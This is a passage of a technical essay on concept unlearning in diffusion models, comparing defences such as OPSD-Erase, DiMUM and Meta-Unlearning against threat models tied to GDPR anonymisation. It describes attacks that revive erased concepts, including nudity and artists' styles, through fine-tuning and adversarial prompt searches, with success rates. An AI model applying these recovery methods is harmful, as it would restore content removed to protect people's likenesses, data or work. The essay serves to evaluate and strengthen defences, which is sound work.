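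A law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), lists factors that may count, including the cost and time needed to get the information, the available technology and any additional information a person might have. In a threat model, most of these would go under budget, knowledge and data. The summary adds that the likely means and the amount of testing may differ between a public model and one that only employees use.

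Public release therefore makes the test harder to pass, because the other "person" could be anyone who downloads the weights and trains the model further. If a published attack recovered someone's personal data within hours on one graphics card, a developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unlikely to be used.

The experiments on unlearning don't show whether a model would pass this test. An automobile isn't personal data, and the GDPR doesn't cover Van Gogh because it protects only living people. Removing one person's face wouldn't make a model anonymous, because the test covers everyone whose data was used to train it.

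Yuan and colleagues' attack suits the legal question better than known misuse. If it brought back someone's face without using any pictures of them, the model must have kept some information about that person. Bringing the face back with an adapter trained on photographs of them wouldn't show this.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) may bring the law even closer to threat modelling. They are open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026) traces this to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that whether data is anonymous depends on the means each organisation has. By that reasoning, an unlearned model might be anonymous for a company that holds only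 its weights, but not for one that also has the original model.

Unlike a security threat model, the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation give some weight to legal bans. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, the draft assumes that people will obey the law unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. Such evidence could include weak enforcement or a history of breaches in comparable situations. The counts of models made to depict real people might qualify, although a regulator would have to decide whether adding a likeness to a model is comparable to extracting one.

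## Matching a defence's claim to the attacker it was tested on

A developer who tells a regulator that an unlearned model is robust has to say which attacker the tests used, because researchers use "robust" in different ways. In *VisualErase* (2026), "robust concept erasure" refers to methods that resist alternative prompts. *Erased but Recoverable* also considers whether the concept stays erased when later users train the model. A reader can compare these claims by filling in the five fields of the threat model from each paper's experiments, which often cover less than its introduction suggests.

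The table matches each claim to the attacker it was tested on for five defences. OPSD-Erase, from Zheng and colleagues, and DiMUM, from Yuan and colleagues, were introduced earlier. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* each present the defence named in their title. The fifth defence, SHACE, comes from *Erased but Recoverable*.

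| Defence | Goal: what counted as success | Access | Knowledge | Data | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD-Erase | Share of prompts that draw the concept | Prompts only | The concept | None | Fixed sets of prompts, 100 to 200 per object |
| DiMUM | Share of pictures that show the concept | Trains the weights | The prompt format | Pictures without the concept | 10,000 or 60,000 steps |
| Meta-Unlearning | Share of pictures that show the concept | Trains the weights | The concept | Pictures of the concept, or unrelated pictures | At most 300 steps |
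| Projected Gradient Unlearning | Passing two thresholds | Trains the weights | The concept | Pictures of other concepts, most similar first | Up to about 500 pictures |
| SHACE | Share of prompts that draw the concept | Trains the weights, then searches for prompts | The concept | A few pictures of an unrelated subject | 200 to 600 steps |

### OPSD-Erase and the attacker who only types

Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks that train the model further, which can in principle bring back any concept. They instead address a possible gap in the unlearning training. Many unlearning methods train on noisy versions of pictures that the original model made, but changing the weights also changes the half-finished pictures the model passes through on its way from noise to image, so the training may never have covered the new ones.

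OPSD-Erase trains on the half-finished pictures that the current model produces. Suppose the developer wants dogs in place of cats. The program generates a picture for "a cat in a garden" and saves every intermediate state $x_{t_j}$. At each state it compares the model's next step with the step that a frozen copy of the original model would take for "a dog in a garden":

$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_\theta(x_{t_j}, c_1) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j}, c_2)\rVert^2\right]$$

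Here $\mu$ is the next intermediate state, $c_1$ is the unwanted prompt and $c_2$ is its replacement. The program gives both models the same unrelated prompts, so that the pictures for those prompts stay as they were.

Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced cats for 96% of prompts worded like the training prompts and 99% of prompts with new wording. OPSD-Erase reduced these figures to 0% and 1%, and Concept Ablation reduced them to 8% and 1%. On Z-Image with OPSD-Erase, a cat appeared for one of 200 newly worded prompts, half of which were in Chinese, although all the training prompts were in English. OPSD-Erase also removed ten objects from Z-Image at once, including bananas, candles and umbrellas, and a vision-language model found none of them in 100 pictures per object.

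Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so these results don't rule out an occasional cat.

The tests with attack prompts covered only unsafe content. They seem to have reused prompts from four published attacks, without searching for new ones against the OPSD-Erase models. If so, they represent a static attacker, even though anyone with open weights can compute gradients. Zheng and colleagues also say that they didn't test image inputs or editing tools. Their results support the claim that someone who types ordinary, reworded or previously published prompts will rarely get the model to produce the erased concept, but they don't cover an attacker who trains the weights.

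OPSD-Erase trains adapters on the attention layers. A developer using it has to merge the adapters into the model's weights before release, because a user could leave out an adapter published as a separate file.

### DiMUM: giving the removed prompt a new picture

Yuan and colleagues designed DiMUM, short for Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization, to withstand DiMRA. Because they blame DiMRA's success on unlearning losses that never settle, DiMUM uses only the ordinary noise-prediction loss:

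1. The developer takes the prompts that name the concept and pairs them with pictures from the retain set. For the Van Gogh style, these pictures were in the Abstractionism style. For CIFAR-10 they came from the next class in the list, so "automobile" got pictures of birds.
2. The program trains the model on these mismatched pairs, $D'_u$, and on the retain set with its correct prompts.

The loss is the sum of the two parts:

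$$L_{\text{DiMUM}}(\theta) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c)\in D'_u,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right] + L_r(\theta)$$

(The formula in the paper's text repeats the first part by mistake, but its algorithm has the correct sum.)

DiMUM adds noise to a picture of a bird and trains the model to predict that noise under the label "automobile", whereas the substitution methods start from pictures of automobiles. Both parts of DiMUM's loss can therefore be low at once, as in ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues argue that the weights settle at a new optimum of the retain loss. DiMRA minimises almost the same loss, so it has little left to improve and the weights stay where they are.

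This argument assumes that the attacker's pictures resemble the retain set. Weights that are optimal for 49 other styles may not be optimal for a set that includes Van Gogh paintings, or for the different loss that Concept Score Relearning uses.

DiMUM also never trains the model on a noisy Van Gogh painting, so the method may do little to change what the model does when it starts from one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes tests of this kind, which supply visual context or alter the path from noise to picture, and they would be a useful check on DiMUM.

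The table shows the Van Gogh results. The FID scores (lower is better) were measured before the attack, and the other columns give the most extreme value reached during 10,000 attack steps.

| Unlearning steps | Highest share of Van Gogh | FID | Lowest share of Abstractionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 42.71 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 40.93 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 48.07 | 91% |

After 2,000 steps, DiMUM had the lowest recovery rate and the best FID of the six methods. With the next most resistant method, Van Gogh's style returned in 35% of pictures. Increasing DiMUM's steps to 5,000 lowered its recovery rate by one percentage point but worsened its FID by about seven points, making it worse than SalUn's 41.00.

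Yuan and colleagues attribute the worse FID to 5,000 steps being too few for such a large model to converge. Yet they treat a high share of Abstractionism as a sign of convergence, and the 5,000-step model had the highest share. A developer would do better to release the 2,000-step model, and should report its 2% and 40.93 together.

DiMUM did less well on some of the small models. These are the results after 20,000 unlearning steps and up to 60,000 attack steps:

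| | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, leaked retain set | 2.8% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 21.7% |
| Recovery, similar pictures | 1.0% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| FID with DiMUM | 14.7 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| FID with SalUn | 16.0 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 19.2 |

After 10,000 steps of DiMUM unlearning, an attacker with the leaked set recovered cats in 72% of pictures and automobiles in 41%. After 40,000 steps, the recovery rates for birds, cats and deer each stayed below 6%, but the paper's FID table covers only the 20,000-step models. Any claim about DiMUM therefore has to state the class and the number of unlearning steps.

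The larger gap is that Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM only against DiMRA. DiMUM should resist this attack best, because its weights are meant to sit at an optimum of DiMRA's loss. They report no attack by someone who knows about DiMUM and adapts the pictures, loss or learning rate to it, or by someone who has pictures of the removed concept.

### Meta-Unlearning: rehearsing the attack

Gao, Pang and colleagues do assume an attacker with pictures of the concept. During unlearning, their program repeatedly copies the weights and trains the copy as an attacker would, on pictures of the concept $D_{FT}$:

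$$\theta' = \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_{FT})$$

It then changes the original weights $\theta$ so that the trained copy $\theta'$ does badly, both on the concept and on the pictures the model should retain. The quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta'; D_{FT}) - \zeta\,\big[L(\theta'; D_r) - L(\theta; D_r)\big],$$

where $\zeta$ sets how much damage to the retained pictures counts. For a small attack step this is approximately

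$$-L(\theta; D_{FT}) + \tau\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta; D_{FT})\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L(\theta; D_{FT})^\top\nabla L(\theta; D_r).$$

The middle term favours weights with a small gradient on the concept, so the attacker's first steps achieve little. The last term favours weights where the two gradients point in opposing directions. Learning the concept then makes the model worse at everything related to it, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction. The approximation holds only near the released weights, so the protection should fade as the attacker trains longer.

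The meta objective's protection weakened under longer attacks in the main test, which removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six unlearning methods. After the shortest attack, which trained the model on varied pictures of nudity, nudity appeared in an average of 27% of generated pictures without the meta objective and 11% with it. After an attack six times as long, the averages were 40% and 29%. Training on unrelated pictures brought nudity back in 15% of pictures without the meta objective and 5% with it. The FID changed by less than three points for every method and improved for two of the six.

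Gao and colleagues also removed the styles of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, from the larger model SDXL. They show sample pictures in which the styles don't return after 100 steps of training, but they give no recovery rates, so the evidence for art styles is weaker than for the main test.

The meta objective that Gao and colleagues added to protect unlearned models against further training did not protect them against adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 65% of the time on a model unlearned with RECE, an existing method, and 63% of the time when the meta objective was added.

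### Projected Gradient Unlearning: hardening a finished model

Projected Gradient Unlearning starts from a model that has already unlearned a concept:

1. The developer picks a few concepts that look like the removed one. For golf balls these included ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs.
2. The program prompts the model for them and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. It finds the directions that account for most of these inputs and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them. A setting $\gamma$ decides what share of the inputs the directions must cover.
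3. It trains the model for another 100 steps, and removes from each gradient the part that lies along those directions: $\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W - \nabla W P$.

The resulting change $\Delta W$ does not affect any input $r$ in the protected directions, because $(W+\Delta W)\,r = W r$. So the developer can continue unlearning without damaging the model's pictures of pearls and eggs.

The paper makes the stronger claim that later training "cannot undo the achieved erasure". That doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the projection applies only to the developer's 100 steps. An attacker can train with ordinary gradients and change the weights in any direction. In the paper's own experiments, some models relearned the concept after hardening.

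In those experiments, the attacker trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages on pictures of other concepts, starting with those closest to the removed one. A concept counts as revived when a classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the pictures match the prompt almost as well as the original model's did. ESD-X changes only the cross-attention layers and ESD-U changes the others. According to the paper, the quickest revival took 50 pictures. The other counts below are estimates based on 50 more pictures per stage. Percentages are the highest share of pictures that showed the concept.

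| Unlearned model | Revival without hardening | Revival with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-U, golf ball | 50 pictures (75%) | About 200 pictures (40%) |
| ESD-X, golf ball | About 200 pictures (55%) | About 200 pictures |
| ESD-U, Van Gogh | About 300 pictures (71%) | None (29%) |
| ESD-X, Van Gogh | None (19%) | None (14%) |
| Unified Concept Editing, Van Gogh | None (24%) | None (14%) |
| Receler, golf ball | None (20%) | None (25%) |
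| Receler, Van Gogh | None (0%) | None (0%) |

The ESD-U result for Van Gogh was 29%, just under the threshold. The paper calls this complete protection, although more than a quarter of the pictures still showed the style. Meta-Unlearning, applied to the same ESD-U model, peaked at 35%, which counts as a failure. It did better for golf balls, with a peak of 22.5% and no revival.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning* concludes from this that its method suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects. One style and one object are too few to establish that. The difference in time and memory is clearer. Projected Gradient Unlearning takes about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, while Meta-Unlearning takes 2 hours and over 40 GB.

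SHACE defends against the same attacker more simply. It leaves the 30 most stable attention heads unchanged during unlearning, because later training would tend to undo any changes to them.

In one test, a model unlearned guns and was then trained on four pictures of a dog. The share of test pictures showing guns rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 34% when the unlearning could change every attention head. Searching for prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk after the dog training raised the share to 16%, compared with 51% for Erased Stable Diffusion. Few other tests combine training with a prompt search, although someone with the weights can easily do both. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE, like other defences that edit weights, has no general guarantee against training on the removed concept itself.

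### Teaching a concept to a model that never had it

An attacker with enough pictures of a concept can teach it to a model even if unlearning removed it completely. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model from scratch on 9.1 million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They replaced CLIP with a text encoder trained only on text, because CLIP's training data includes pictures of art. They then trained adapters on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists.

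In a study, 42 participants judged the results about as close to the artists' styles as those from the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter missed some art, but a manual check of 10,000 training pictures found no paintings and only 71 pictures with other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. By contrast, Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion was trained on over 191 million pictures containing art.

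Earlier exposure to art mattered more for StyleAligned, a method that copies a style from a reference picture without training an adapter. Its style score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photograph model. So an attacker who is willing to train may gain little from the model's earlier exposure to art, while one who isn't may depend on it.

No change to the weights can therefore make a style impossible to learn for someone who has a couple of dozen examples and the skill to train an adapter. A better question is whether the unlearned model learns the concept more cheaply than a model that never saw it. Let $K_u(q)$ be the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to reach recovery rate $q$, and $K_0(q)$ the number that a never-trained model needs with the same pictures and settings:

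$$\rho(q) = \frac{K_u(q)}{K_0(q)}$$

If the unlearned model needs 60 steps and the never-trained one 600, $\rho$ is 0.1 and much of the concept remains after unlearning. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the unlearned model gives this attacker no head start, which is the most that removing a concept can achieve. A value above 1 means the defence makes the concept harder to learn than it is for the never-trained model, as Meta-Unlearning is meant to do. The developer should then check that users can still teach the model harmless concepts.

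Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. Ren and colleagues compare the quality of results from a model with art in its training data and one without, but neither model had unlearned anything. The handwritten-digit test in Concept Inversion compares an unlearned model with one never trained on the removed concept, but the attacker could only learn a new word, not change the weights.

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) fine-tuned unlearned models with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a subject from a few pictures. This took about four minutes on one gaming graphics card. Across ten kinds of object, fine-tuning raised the share of recognisable pictures from 0.5% to 47% for models unlearned with Erased Stable Diffusion, and from 11% to 58% for those unlearned with Unified Concept Editing. The share for the original model was 75%.

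Liu and Zhang's results don't show that the concepts were only dormant, as they conclude. Without a comparison model that had never been trained on the concepts, they can't rule out that the new pictures taught the concepts from scratch. Some of the style results suggest this happened. For the painter Caravaggio, the retrained model's pictures scored 0.97 for matching a description of the style, while the original model's scored 0.23, so the model must have picked up something it didn't have before unlearning. The timing also comes from an odd choice of object, the cassette player, which even the original model drew recognisably in only 7% of pictures.

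Training a never-trained control takes little compute for CIFAR-10, where it can be a small model trained on nine of the ten classes. Large models need far more. The photograph model took 11,432 hours on A100 cards, which was low by the standards of the field.

A developer could avoid most of the cost by inventing a style and fine-tuning two copies of a public model, one with that style in the training pictures and one without. They would then unlearn the style from the first copy and use the second as the control. This would measure how much of the style a given unlearning method leaves behind, but it wouldn't answer the question for Van Gogh, whose style is already in the public model.

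### A worked statement

Suppose a company trains a text-to-image model about the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on licensed pictures. An illustrator then withdraws permission. The company uses unlearning to remove the illustrator's style from the model, publishes the new weights with a prompting guide, and keeps the original weights private. Its threat model could read as follows.

| Field | Statement |
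|---|---|
| Goal | Get recognisable imitations of the illustrator on request. The attack succeeds if they make up 5% of pictures or more. |
| Access | The attacker can read, differentiate and change the released weights, and keeps them for good. The attacker has no earlier version and had no influence on the original training. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the prompt format, the illustrator's name and the unlearning method. |
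| Data | Attacker A has any pictures except the illustrator's, including pictures that the released model generates. Attacker B also has 20 of the illustrator's pictures. |
| Budget | One 24 GB graphics card, 100,000 generated pictures and 20,000 training steps. |

The company can hope to keep attacker A below 5%. Against attacker B it can only promise that relearning the style costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never saw it. The statement calls for these tests, all on the exact file that the company will publish:

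1. Generate pictures from plain and reworded prompts with many different seeds. Do the same with a never-trained control, to see how often the classifier finds the style by mistake.
2. Try known attack prompts, then search for new prompts and new word vectors using the released weights.
3. Train the model as attacker A would, on pictures that the released model made from every prompt a stranger might try. Repeat this with pictures from elsewhere, with an adapter and with a second optimiser, and record the highest recovery rate.
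4. Fine-tune the model on an unrelated subject, as an ordinary user might, and repeat the prompt search.
5. Ask someone who knows the unlearning method to design an attack against it, including the kinds of test without text that Lu and colleagues propose.
6. Train the released model and the control on the illustrator's 20 pictures, and compare the number of steps each needs.
7. Measure the quality of the model's other pictures, and check that users can still teach it new subjects.

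With invented figures, the company's public claim might be: "In 20,000 steps of training on other people's pictures, no attack we tried made our model imitate the illustrator in more than 3% of its pictures. A model that never saw the illustrator's work did so in 1%. When trained on 20 of the illustrator's pictures, our model relearned the style in 550 steps, and the other model learned it in 600." A reader could check each part of this claim and easily see that it doesn't cover an attacker who has the original weights.

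Published tests show several mistakes that the company should avoid:

- A damaged model can look like a safe one. When Zheng and colleagues removed ten objects from Z-Image with a method modelled on Erased Stable Diffusion, the objects fell to between 3% and 50% of pictures. But the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, also fell from 61 to 15. OPSD-Erase kept it at 60.
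- A defence can't protect unlearning that never worked. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* includes a model that still drew golf balls 80% of the time after Unified Concept Editing. Hardening made no difference to it, and the paper rightly reports it as a separate case.
- Developers can tune a defence to the test. The same paper tried four values of $\gamma$ against its attack and reported the best for each concept. Van Gogh revived at two of the four, and the value that worked best for golf balls was one of those two. A developer should choose such settings first and then test them on a different concept or attack.
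- One attack can give a misleading trend. After the dog training in *Erased but Recoverable*, the success rate of P4D against Erased Stable Diffusion fell from 47% to 24%, as if the model had become safer. Over the same training, the share of guns in the basic test rose from 2% to 24%.
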